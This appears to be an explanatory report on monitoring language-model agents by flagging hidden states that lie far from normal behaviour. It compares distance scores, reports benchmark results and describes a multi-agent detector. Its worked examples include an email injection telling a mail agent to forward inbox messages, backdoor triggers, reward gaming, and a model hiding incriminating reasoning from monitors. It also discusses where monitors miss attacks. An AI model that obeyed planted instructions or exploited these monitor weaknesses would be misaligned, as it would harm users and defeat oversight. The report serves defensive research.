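# Detecting misbehaviour in language-model agents from hidden states that lie far from normal

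## What does the detector compare, and with what?

Hidden-state anomaly detection monitors a language model through the numbers it computes rather than the text it writes. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which users never see. An operator records these lists while the model behaves well, summarises them, and raises an alarm when a new list lies too far from that summary of normal behaviour. The models in this report are agents, which repeatedly call tools, such as a mail search or a calendar, and act on the results.

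People examine hidden states because text can look harmless. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built attacks that copy the format and style of ordinary requests. Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading it. That finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI rates Astra as better behaved overall.

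### From one token to a table of numbers

A model first splits its text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, the open model gpt-oss-20b, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token it stores an embedding, which is a vector of 2,880 numbers. When the token "meeting" appears in an email, the model looks up its embedding and passes it through 24 layers.

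Each layer works in two stages. In the first, attention, the model copies information from earlier tokens into the present one. In the second, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, it processes the present token's vector on its own. Neither stage overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. If h₄ is the vector after layer 4, and a₅ and m₅ are what the two stages of layer 5 compute, then

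h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅.

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer writes into it until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

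A hidden state, or activation, is the residual stream at one token after one layer. Its individual entries mean little. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. It is therefore natural to compare whole vectors. Attention carries information forward, so the state at the last token of a mail can reflect the entire mail and everything before it. This is why a detector can work from very few tokens.

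For gpt-oss-20b, the full table holds 24 times 2,880, or 69,120, numbers for every token. An operator who runs the model with Hugging Face's widely used software can request them. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the program returns one array for the embeddings and one for each layer, with a full vector for every token. A run of 2,000 tokens produces a table of about 138 million numbers, and a run that fills the model's context of 131,072 tokens produces about nine billion. A bigger model such as Llama 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), so its table holds more than nine times as many numbers per token.

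In practice a detector uses a small part of this, often the state at one layer and one token. It can also use the differences between states. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts each layer's state from the next layer's at the last token of the prompt. By the equation above, each difference is only what a single layer added.

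### The agent loop, and when to record

Suppose a user tells an agent to book an hour next week with the people Priya names in her email about the budget. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent follows, and a mail agent can use the same one. A program around the model puts the instruction and a description of the available tools into a prompt. The model generates reasoning and then a tool call, in this case a mail search. The program carries out the search, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. One pass through the cycle is a step, and the whole sequence for one task is a run.

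In the first step, the agent finds Priya's email, which contains three names. An attacker has added a line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to a given address before booking anything. In the second step, the agent either opens the calendar or starts forwarding messages.

The operator can record a state at any token, but a few moments stand out:

- the end of the user's instruction, before the agent has done anything
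- the end of a tool result, when the model has processed the mail and written nothing yet
- the end of the reasoning, just before the tool call
- the tool call itself
- the final answer to the user

These moments are easy to find in some models. The gpt-oss models write reasoning, tool calls and final answers into separate channels, with special tokens at the message boundaries. The moment just before the tool call is useful because an alarm there still comes in time to keep the ten messages in the inbox. In the coding agent that Bolin describes, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so recording at each step can reuse the server's earlier computation and compute hidden states only for the new tokens.

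*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one test environment for this situation, with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. It pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and a program checks whether the agent completed each, which gives the experimenter a ground truth. In an AgentDojo run printed in *ToolSafe* (2026), the user asks for a summary of one day's appointments, and a calendar entry contains a planted message that claims to come from the user. The agent then reasons that it must first send the email the entry asks for.

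### What counts as misbehaviour

The attack on the mail agent is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that the agent reads. (In a direct injection, the instruction arrives in the user's own input.) Misbehaviour means obeying the instruction, not merely reading it, since any agent that does its job and opens Priya's mail will read the planted line. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) takes its title from this distinction, and a detector can easily make the mistake of flagging an agent that has only read the instruction. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes that a model may also represent a risk, or even put it into words, and still make the unsafe tool call.

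An agent can also go wrong without a planted instruction, by acting on a false record such as a forged calendar entry or tampered notes from an earlier task. Xu and colleagues include both false tool outputs and poisoned memories among their attacks. In principle, these seem hard for the method to detect. An agent that trusts a forged entry may go through the same steps as an agent with a true one, and it isn't obvious why its hidden states should look unusual.

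An agent games its reward when it raises the measure of success without doing the work. For example, an agent scored by the number of meetings it books could fill the calendar with meetings nobody attends. In measurement tampering, a closely related problem, the reported measurement differs from the truth. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) discusses earlier attempts to detect such tampering. It also defines a backdoored model as one that has learned in training to respond maliciously to texts that contain a certain trigger. A backdoored mail agent might work flawlessly for months, then forward the inbox when a particular phrase arrives.

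Agents can also take destructive actions nobody asked for. OpenAI lists unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and the circumvention of controls. The mail agent, for example, might delete three existing appointments because they clash with the new one.

These failures have different causes, and an operator cannot expect to have examples of all of them in advance. A single detector trained only on normal behaviour might still catch them all. This approach assumes that misbehaviour makes hidden states more unusual than harmless novelty does.

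### The four parts of the detector

The reference set is a collection of hidden states from behaviour that the operator trusts to be normal. For the mail agent, it might consist of the states just before each tool call in two hundred checked runs. The prototype is a summary of that set, in the simplest case its average vector. The anomaly score measures how far a new state lies from the prototype, and the threshold is the score above which the operator gets an alarm. AcMAS, which Xu and colleagues built for groups of agents, has these four parts. Its reference set contains states from benign runs, and its prototype is their average after each is scaled to length one. Its anomaly score is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and its threshold is 0.12.

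A detector can also summarise normal data without averaging it. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) uses a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around the normal data and treats everything outside it as an outlier. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes several more detectors. One scores a state by how improbable it is under a distribution fitted to safe examples, and another trains a small network to map safe examples close to a fixed point. All of these are one-class detectors, meaning they learn only from normal examples.

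A detector whose prototype comes from normal behaviour alone may still need labelled attacks to set its threshold. Xu and colleagues, for example, calibrate the threshold on a validation set to balance false alarms against missed attacks, which they can count only if the set includes known attacks.

### How a probe differs, and a monitor that reads text

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states labelled as coming from good or bad behaviour. It learns which differences between states go with the label. This gives it an advantage over the one-class detector, which has no information about which differences matter. For example, harmless mail in Portuguese may push the agent's state far from a prototype that the operator built on English mail, whereas a probe trained on enough labelled cases may learn to ignore the language. But a probe needs examples of the misbehaviour, and it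 may not respond to a kind that was missing from its training.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on correct and incorrect tool actions still works when someone attacks the agent. "Benign" in the title means that no attacker was present during training. Because the training data include labelled errors, the probe is not a one-class detector. Johnston and colleagues compared the two approaches on models they had trained to answer correctly when one type of name appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when another did. They fitted most of their detectors without any labelled examples of the faulty behaviour. The supervised probe used for comparison had learned to separate misconceptions from true statements.

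Monitors that read only text don't need hidden states. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses the log of tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order, which an operator can collect at the network gateway. A guard model is a second language model that reads the agent's inputs or outputs and writes a verdict on them. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) instead computes a safety score from internal states. It also points out that safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across a run, which matters for every kind of monitor. For example, forwarding ten messages is fine if the user asked for it.

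Text monitors have the advantage of not needing the model's internals, which a hidden-state detector requires and most customers of a commercial model never get. Bolin notes that inference usually sits behind a text-only interface, and in his example even the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary plus an encrypted block. So only the company running a closed model can build a hidden-state detector for it, but anyone can build one for an open model they run on their own machines. Xu and colleagues accordingly tested their detector on open models, including gpt-oss-20b.

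### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose the operator tries the detector on ten runs of the mail agent whose outcome is already known, and gets these (invented) anomaly scores:

| Runs | Anomaly scores |
| --- | --- |
| Five normal runs | 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.14 |
| Five bad runs | 0.07, 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21 |

With the threshold at 0.12, four of the five bad runs raise an alarm, so the recall (the share of bad cases that raise an alarm) is 80%. One of the five normal runs also raises an alarm, so the false positive rate (the share of normal cases that raise an alarm) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.15 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 60%. At 0.06, the detector catches every bad run but also flags three of the five normal ones.

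AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Five bad and five normal runs make 25 pairs. The bad run at 0.07 scores higher than two of the normal runs, the one at 0.13 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The bad run therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100, so the 99.41 in a table by Xu and colleagues means 0.9941.

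The AUROC of 0.84 doesn't depend on which threshold the operator picks, so the operator can't work out from it how many alarms to expect. If the agent completes a thousand normal runs a day, a threshold with a 20% false positive rate would produce about two hundred false alarms a day.

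## How is the distance from normal measured?

The simplest anomaly scores compare a hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, with the average of the reference set. Others also use the set's spread, while others keep every state in the set or train a small network on it. The formulas are the same whether h comes from one token or from pooling several. In gpt-oss-20b, d is 2,880, and many of the practical difficulties arise because d is so large.

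### Three distances in two dimensions

In a simplified example, a model's hidden states consist of two numbers. They average (10, 0) in normal behaviour. The first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.2, and they vary independently, so the normal states form a long, thin cloud along the first axis. The model then produces three new states: (14, 0), (10, 1) and (2, 0).

The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance to the average m, written ‖h − m‖. It gives 4, 1 and 8.

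The cosine distance is

1 − ⟨h, m⟩ / (‖h‖ ‖m‖),

where ⟨h, m⟩ is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The states (14, 0) and (2, 0) point in exactly the same direction as the average, so both score 0. For (10, 1) the formula gives 1 − 10/√101, or about 0.005.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference in units of the normal spread. Here, dividing each difference by the standard deviation along its axis gives 4/2 = 2 for (14, 0), 1/0.2 = 5 for (10, 1) and 8/2 = 4 for (2, 0).

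| State | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (14, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 1) | 1 | 0.005 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Euclidean distance ranks (2, 0) as the farthest from normal and (10, 1) as the closest. Cosine distance ranks (10, 1) as the farthest, with a score of 0.005 compared with about 0.0002 for a typical state in this cloud. It does not distinguish the other two from a perfectly normal state, although (2, 0) is only a fifth as long as the average. Mahalanobis distance also ranks (10, 1) as the farthest, with (2, 0) close behind and (14, 0) last.

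If the cloud is Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction, a point's Mahalanobis distance determines what fraction of normal states lie farther out. That fraction is about one in seven for (14, 0), one in 3,000 for (2, 0), and one in 270,000 for (10, 1).

### Cosine distance to an average of unit vectors

To build a cosine detector, the operator scales each of the n reference states to length one, giving unit vectors u₁ to uₙ, and averages them:

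μ = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.

Unless all the unit vectors point the same way, μ is shorter than one. The operator can rescale it to length one or leave it alone. In the second case the score of a new state h, itself scaled to length one, is 1 − ⟨h, μ⟩. Its average over the reference set follows in two lines, because averaging the dot products is the same as taking one dot product with the average:

average of (1 − ⟨uᵢ, μ⟩) = 1 − ⟨average of uᵢ, μ⟩

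= 1 − ⟨μ, μ⟩ = 1 − ‖μ‖².

The same quantity is the average cosine distance between two states drawn at random, with replacement, from the reference set, so it measures how widely the states' directions vary. With a rescaled μ, the average score is 1 − ‖μ‖ instead.

Both versions rank states identically, since ⟨h, μ⟩ is the cosine multiplied by the constant ‖μ‖. But a threshold set for one version can't be used unchanged for the other. If ‖μ‖ is 0.95, reference states score 0.0975 on average without rescaling and 0.05 with it. Without rescaling, their average score would exceed the threshold of 0.12 that Xu and colleagues use if ‖μ‖ fell below about 0.94.

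This score takes very little memory and compute, since the operator stores d numbers and does d multiplications per state. Estimating the average also takes little data. When Xu and colleagues moved their detector to a new domain, its performance fell, and 50 to 100 harmless runs from that domain were enough to re-estimate the average.

The score misses anything that changes only the length of a state. It also weights all directions equally, so a deviation counts as much along a direction in which normal states vary widely as along one in which they hardly vary. Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help once all vectors have length one, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship in its detector.

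### Mahalanobis distance

In more than two dimensions the numbers in a hidden state usually vary together, so dividing each by its own standard deviation isn't enough. The operator computes a covariance matrix C, the average of (hᵢ − m)(hᵢ − m)ᵀ over the reference set. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and its other entries describe how each pair of numbers varies together. The distance is

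M(h) = √( (h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m) ).

It is easier to see what this does in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered so that the reference set varies most along the first, next most along the second, and so on. If zⱼ is the part of h − m that lies along component j, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the reference set along it, then

M² = z₁²/σ₁² + z₂²/σ₂² + … + z_d²/σ_d².

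Ganguly and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC was 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for Euclidean. Their vectors came from separate models that turn a text into a single vector, so the result concerns the geometry of text embeddings in general, not an agent's hidden states.

The drawback is the size of the matrix C, which has 2,880² entries (about 8.3 million) for gpt-oss-20b. Storing them is easy, but estimating them takes a lot of data from normal behaviour.

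### When there are too few normal states

If the mail agent's reference set has 200 states, their differences from the average add up to zero, so they span at most 199 dimensions. Every difference has a dot product of zero with any direction v in the other 2,681 dimensions, so the variance along v is zero and Cv = 0. The matrix C therefore has no inverse, because it sends a nonzero vector to zero. The formula with principal components would divide by σⱼ² = 0, and even the smallest deviation along v would count as infinitely many standard deviations.

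Having slightly more states than dimensions makes C invertible, but the problem remains because the formula divides by the variances, and the smallest ones tend to be estimated as far too small.

Shrinkage replaces C with C + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to every variance:

M² = z₁²/(σ₁² + λ) + … + z_d²/(σ_d² + λ).

No denominator can now be smaller than λ. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0.01 gives distances of about 2.0, 4.5 and 4.0, and the ranking stays the same. With λ = 1 they become 1.8, 1.0 and 3.6, which puts them in the same order as the Euclidean distances. So a large λ makes the score stable by discarding what the operator learned about the narrow directions.

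*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* adds λI in this way, and its results show how the best λ depends on the amount of data. When the researchers fitted one covariance matrix to about 165,000 states, the smallest value they tried, 0.00001, was best on all six models. When they instead divided a transformed version of the data into clusters and fitted a matrix to each, the largest value, 0.1, was best on five of the six.

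Another option is to keep only the first k principal components, where the reference set has enough variation to measure, and compute the distance using those. Johnston and colleagues tried this variant alongside the full distance. It misses anomalies that lie in the dropped components. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the first component would give (10, 1) a score of zero. Measuring only what lies outside the first k components would catch (10, 1) but miss (2, 0).

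A cruder option is to ignore the correlations and keep only the diagonal of C, which leaves d variances to estimate. Johnston and colleagues did this for one type of feature.

These remedies don't change the fact that hardly any normal state lies near the average in high-dimensional data. For a Gaussian cloud in 2,880 dimensions, the typical Mahalanobis distance is about √2,880, or 54, and nearly all states fall within two or three units of that. Ganguly and colleagues found that the vectors for 10,000 safe texts, each 1,024 numbers long, also formed a hollow shell. A state at distance 20 would therefore be extremely unusual, yet the detector would rate it as safer than any state in the reference set. An operator concerned about this can instead score how far a state's Mahalanobis distance is from the typical value.

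### The method's origin in image classifiers

Researchers first developed much of this for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took the vector f(x) that a classifier computes for an image x just before its final layer. They computed an average μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix C for all classes together, and scored an image by its squared distance to the nearest class:

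the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work had discussed a similar idea. Lee and colleagues justified the idea theoretically. If each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same covariance, then the probability of each class given the vector has the form that a classifier's final layer computes. They inferred that a trained classifier's vectors might follow such Gaussians. The theory suggests this but does not prove it, and the inference does not apply to a middle layer of a language model, which has no list of classes.

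In the method's best-known test, a network had learned to classify the everyday objects of the CIFAR-100 dataset, and the outliers were photographs of scenes from another dataset, LSUN. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the method detected 90.9% of the outliers, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

Much of that performance came from two additions to the distance. Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers, and they altered each image slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it. In another test, with photographs of house numbers as the outliers, the plain distance detected 54.5% and the full method 96.4%. They tuned the additions on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers of the same kind as those in the test. When they replaced the tuning outliers with artificially perturbed images, detection in the LSUN test fell from 90.9% to 56.6%,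 so the higher figure depends on having examples of the anomaly.

Separate averages with a shared covariance matrix could also suit an agent. The mail agent might have one average for calendar calls and another for mail searches, so that a normal search doesn't look odd just because calendar calls are more common. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the matrix is shared because each class usually has too few examples to estimate its own.

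### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

An average is a poor summary if normal behaviour comes in several separate groups, because the average may fall in the empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour score instead keeps every reference state and measures the distance from h to the k-th closest one.

The method needs little storage or computation with 200 reference states, but both grow with the size of the set. With 165,000 states from gpt-oss-20b, the operator stores about 475 million numbers and, without a search index, reads all of them for every new state. The method also treats every reference state as normal, so if k misbehaving states are included, later states that resemble them will score as normal.

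Its other weakness is that groups differ in how tightly they are packed. Suppose that states before mail searches typically lie 0.1 apart and states before final answers lie 1 apart. A new state 0.5 from the mail searches is much stranger than one 1.5 from the final answers, but the nearest-neighbour distance ranks them the other way round. The local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues also used, corrects for this by comparing densities. Let r(o) be the distance from a reference state o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, and let N(h) be the k reference states nearest to h. Then:

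- reach(h, o) is the larger of r(o) and ‖h − o‖
- density(h) is one divided by the average of reach(h, o) over N(h)
- LOF(h) is the average of density(o) over N(h), divided by density(h)

A score near 1 means that h's neighbourhood is about as crowded as those of its neighbours. In the example, the state near the mail searches would score about 5 and the one near the final answers about 1.5. The choice of k still matters, because a small clump of bad states counts as a crowded neighbourhood if k is smaller than the number of states in the clump.

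Ganguly and colleagues compute four statistics for each new text, one of which counts the reference texts that are closer to the new text than to their own k-th nearest neighbour. They repeat this with three text-embedding models and fit a one-class detector to the resulting twelve numbers. When catching 95% of the offensive texts in one benchmark, the detector also flagged 2.0% of the safe prompts, while the best existing method flagged 75.2%. The safe prompts were instructions to an assistant and the offensive texts were tweets, so some of this separation may come from the difference in genre.

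### Mixtures and learned boundaries

A Gaussian mixture represents normal behaviour as K Gaussian clouds. Cloud k has a weight πₖ, an average μₖ and a covariance matrix Cₖ, and the score is the negative logarithm of the probability density at h:

s(h) = −log( π₁ N(h; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, C_K) ).

With one cloud (K = 1), a Gaussian mixture ranks states exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. With more clouds, it can describe separate groups without the operator having to store every state. People often use diagonal covariance matrices to reduce the data needed, so ten clouds take only about 58,000 numbers for gpt-oss-20b. The mixture then misses a state that breaks a correlation within a cloud if each number stays in its usual range. The operator also has to choose K.

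A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary instead. Its score is

s(h) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²).

The exponential measures how similar h is to reference state hᵢ, falling from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ, and most weights end up at zero. The setting ν is both the maximum share of reference states that may fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that keep a nonzero weight. With 165,000 reference states and ν = 0.1, the operator must compare each new state with at least 16,500 of them. The setting γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from all normal data, every exponential is close to zero, so the score levels off at ρ and no longer reflects how far a state is from normal.

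Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a small network φ to map the reference states close to a fixed point c, and scores a new state by

s(h) = ‖φ(h) − c‖².

The danger is that a network can meet the training goal perfectly by mapping every input, normal or not, to c. Even if it doesn't do this, nothing in the training goal makes it preserve differences that never occur in normal data, and misbehaviour might show up in those differences. Context vector data description (CVDD) is a related method that uses several centres instead of one.

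### Autoencoders and unseen features

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector and then tries to rebuild it. If E is the compressing part and D the rebuilding part, the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

s(h) = ‖h − D(E(h))‖².

An autoencoder trained on normal states should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, but it may not if it has enough capacity to reconstruct almost anything. An autoencoder without nonlinear steps learns the same subspace as the first k principal components, so its reconstruction error is a state's distance from that subspace. Like those components, it misses unusual states that lie within the subspace. In the two-dimensional example, it would reconstruct (2, 0) perfectly.

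A sparse autoencoder expands the vector instead of compressing it. Researchers use it because a model seems to represent more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, by giving each concept a direction and adding up the few directions that apply at the moment. The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z of features,

z = ReLU(W h + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its feature. Training minimises

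‖h − D(z)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

and the second term pushes most features to zero. For gpt-oss-20b, one sparse autoencoder in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* had 16,384 features, of which about 48 were active for an average input.

This allows a very simple anomaly score. Johnston and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in their trusted data, then counted how many other features were active in a new state. If the mail agent's trusted runs activated 9,000 features, and three others become active just before a tool call, the score is 3. Scoring takes little compute once the autoencoder exists. But the count depends heavily on how much trusted data there is, since many harmless features never appear in a small set. The score also misses states in which familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination or at an unfamiliar strength.

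Some evidence suggests that how strongly features are active matters. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* groups similar responses into clusters. For each cluster, it lists the features active in most of the safe responses and those active in most of the unsafe ones. In the median cluster, the two lists shared at least 94% of their combined features on every model, so safe and unsafe responses differed mainly in how strongly the features were active. However, the comparison covered only features that are common in safe text, and rarer features may still differ.

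### How the scores compare on the same data

The same study, from September 2026, compares most of these scores on six open models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, it collected about 206,000 safe examples, including mathematics, code, general instructions, correct refusals and the harmless parts of three safety benchmarks. It fitted each detector to 80% of these and held back the rest. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples came from requests for harmful content, toxic language and eight kinds of automated or handwritten attack. The hidden state was the residual stream at the last token of the model's own response, and the examples were single responses rather than agent runs.

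The study also introduces two detectors. FreqMask-KM converts states to sparse-autoencoder features, divides the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, and keeps only the features most often active in safe data. Its score is the sum of absolute differences from the nearest cluster's centre. LearnedMask-LoRA learns a separate selection of features for each cluster and scores by reconstruction error.

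The table shows average results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, and shows gpt-oss-20b separately. Recall is measured at the threshold that flags 5% of held-back safe examples.

| Score | AUROC, five models | Recall, five models | AUROC, gpt-oss-20b | Recall, gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 62% | 0.92 | 72% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 47% | 0.90 | 54% |
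| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 61% | 0.93 | 73% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 48% | 0.84 | 42% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.86 | 44% | 0.85 | 57% |
| CVDD | 0.69 | 38% | 0.71 | 43% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.49 | 6% | 0.54 | 8% |
| Probe (trained on unsafe labels) | 0.99 | 94% | 0.99 | 95% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance does nearly as well as the new methods by AUROC, but the Gaussian mixture and LearnedMask-LoRA catch noticeably more unsafe responses at the 5% threshold. These two still miss almost four unsafe responses in ten, compared with about one in seventeen for the probe. Deep SVDD does no better than guessing, which is consistent with the concern about its training goal. On the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), no one-class score reached an AUROC of 0.80.

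The study attributes its methods' success to local sparsity, meaning that similar inputs share a small set of active features. In a typical cluster, about 18 to 41 principal components held 90% of the variance, depending on the model, which helps explain why detection works in a space of 16,384 features. It's less clear that a detector has to use this sparsity separately in each cluster. A version of FreqMask-KM that chose its features separately for each cluster averaged only 0.79, well below the version with one selection for all clusters.

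The one-class results in the table are somewhat optimistic because the researchers fitted the detectors to safe data but chose the best settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. With 100 clusters, increasing the number of features FreqMask-KM kept from 50 to 200 raised its AUROC from 0.38 to 0.92 on Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.75 on gpt-oss-20b. An operator with only normal data could not have known which setting to use.

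Training time gives little reason to prefer one method over another. On a single older graphics card, Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian mixtures and support vector machines took 5 to 20 minutes to fit, and LearnedMask-LoRA took about an hour.

### What a distance leaves out

Even a perfect description of normal behaviour would not make a perfect detector. Suppose the operator knows exactly how likely each hidden state is under normal behaviour, p_normal(h), and under misbehaviour, p_bad(h), and will tolerate a fixed rate of false alarms. Divide all possible states into small cells. Flagging a cell costs its share of normal states in false alarms and gains its share of bad states in recall. To get the most recall for the budget, the operator should flag the cells with the highest ratio

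p_bad(h) / p_normal(h)

first, and continue until the budget runs out. Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

A distance from normal can at best capture the denominator. It ranks states correctly if p_bad is the same everywhere, in other words if misbehaviour is equally likely to produce any hidden state at all. Here is an invented case in which it isn't:

| What the mail agent is doing | Share of normal states | Share of bad states | Ratio |
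| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching mail in English | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Forwarding messages | 6% | 76% | 12.7 |
| Reading mail in Portuguese | 4% | 4% | 1 |

A detector that flags the rarest kind of normal state will flag the Portuguese mail. It flags 4% of normal states and 4% of bad ones, which is no better than flagging states at random. It misses every instance of forwarding, because users often ask the agent to forward messages. If the operator knew the ratios, they could flag two in three forwarding states at random and catch 51% of bad states at the same 4% false-alarm rate.

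The first of these errors, flagging harmless novelty, is easy to produce. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tests FreqMask-KM on two kinds of harmless text absent from the reference set, everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the method flagged between 12% and 92% of the new texts, depending on the model. When the new texts counted as normal, its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75.

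The researchers fixed this by labelling 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, about 3,100 and 540 texts, and using them to rescale the score within each cluster. AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on all six models. The fix worked because the unsafe texts and the new harmless texts fell into different clusters, but it requires examples of misbehaviour, so the detector is no longer one-class.

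Johnston and colleagues tried to estimate the ratio without labels. They fitted one Gaussian to trusted data and another to a batch of unlabelled test data that contained both normal and anomalous cases, then compared how likely each state was under the two. On Mistral 7B this gave an average AUROC of 0.828, hardly better than the 0.816 of plain Mahalanobis distance. The method also requires a batch in which misbehaviour is common enough to affect the second Gaussian.

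The other error, missing misbehaviour that looks familiar, is harder to reduce using normal data, because lowering the threshold also flags more of everything else. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, every model had some clusters in which unsafe responses lay closer to the centre than safe ones. The researchers also tested an attack that adjusts a prompt until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to a Llama model and 47 of 50 to a small Qwen model. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to lower the anomaly score.

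## How does such a detector work in a system of several agents?

A multi-agent system divides a task among several language models that send one another messages. One agent might search the user's mail, another draft the replies and a third check the drafts. If a planted instruction takes over the first agent, the other two treat its output as ordinary work, and the damage spreads. Xu and colleagues built AcMAS, a detector that monitors such systems. It uses cosine distance to an average of unit vectors, the score that takes the least computation of those described so far, and applies it to agents at work instead of single responses.

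### From a finished reply to an alarm

The operator first runs the team on harmless tasks, 100 times by default. Each time an agent finishes a reply, the operator saves the final-layer hidden state at the reply's last token. Xu and colleagues chose the last token because attention lets that token draw on everything before it, and the final layer because they expect it to hold the most abstract content. The operator scales each saved vector to length one and averages them all to get the prototype μ.

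From then on, the operator takes the same state from every new reply and computes its cosine distance from μ, 1 − ⟨h, μ⟩. A reply whose dot product with μ is 0.93 scores 0.07 and passes. A reply with a dot product of 0.81 scores 0.19, above the threshold of 0.12, so the operator gets an alarm for that agent.

A threshold of 0.12 is strict. Because AcMAS does not rescale μ, the average reference state scores below 0.12 only if randomly chosen pairs of normal replies have an average cosine similarity above 0.88. This condition is much easier to meet if all the replies come from the same kind of task.

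AcMAS scores each agent independently of the others, even though Xu and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that compromised agents influence one another and end up with similar hidden states. A lone compromised agent therefore gets the same score as one of several. The benefit is that the operator doesn't need to know which agent talks to which. If the agents run on different models, the operator needs a separate prototype and threshold for each model, since their vectors aren't comparable. In all the tests, the agents in a team ran on the same model.

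### A prototype that moves

Some teams of agents act in rounds, in which every agent answers the same question, reads the other agents' replies and answers again. In other teams, each agent has its own role and queue of work, and it acts whenever the work it depends on is ready. Xu and colleagues call the first arrangement synchronous and the second asynchronous.

When agents act in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each one:

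μ_new = 0.7 μ_old + 0.3 × (average unit vector of the agents it did not flag).

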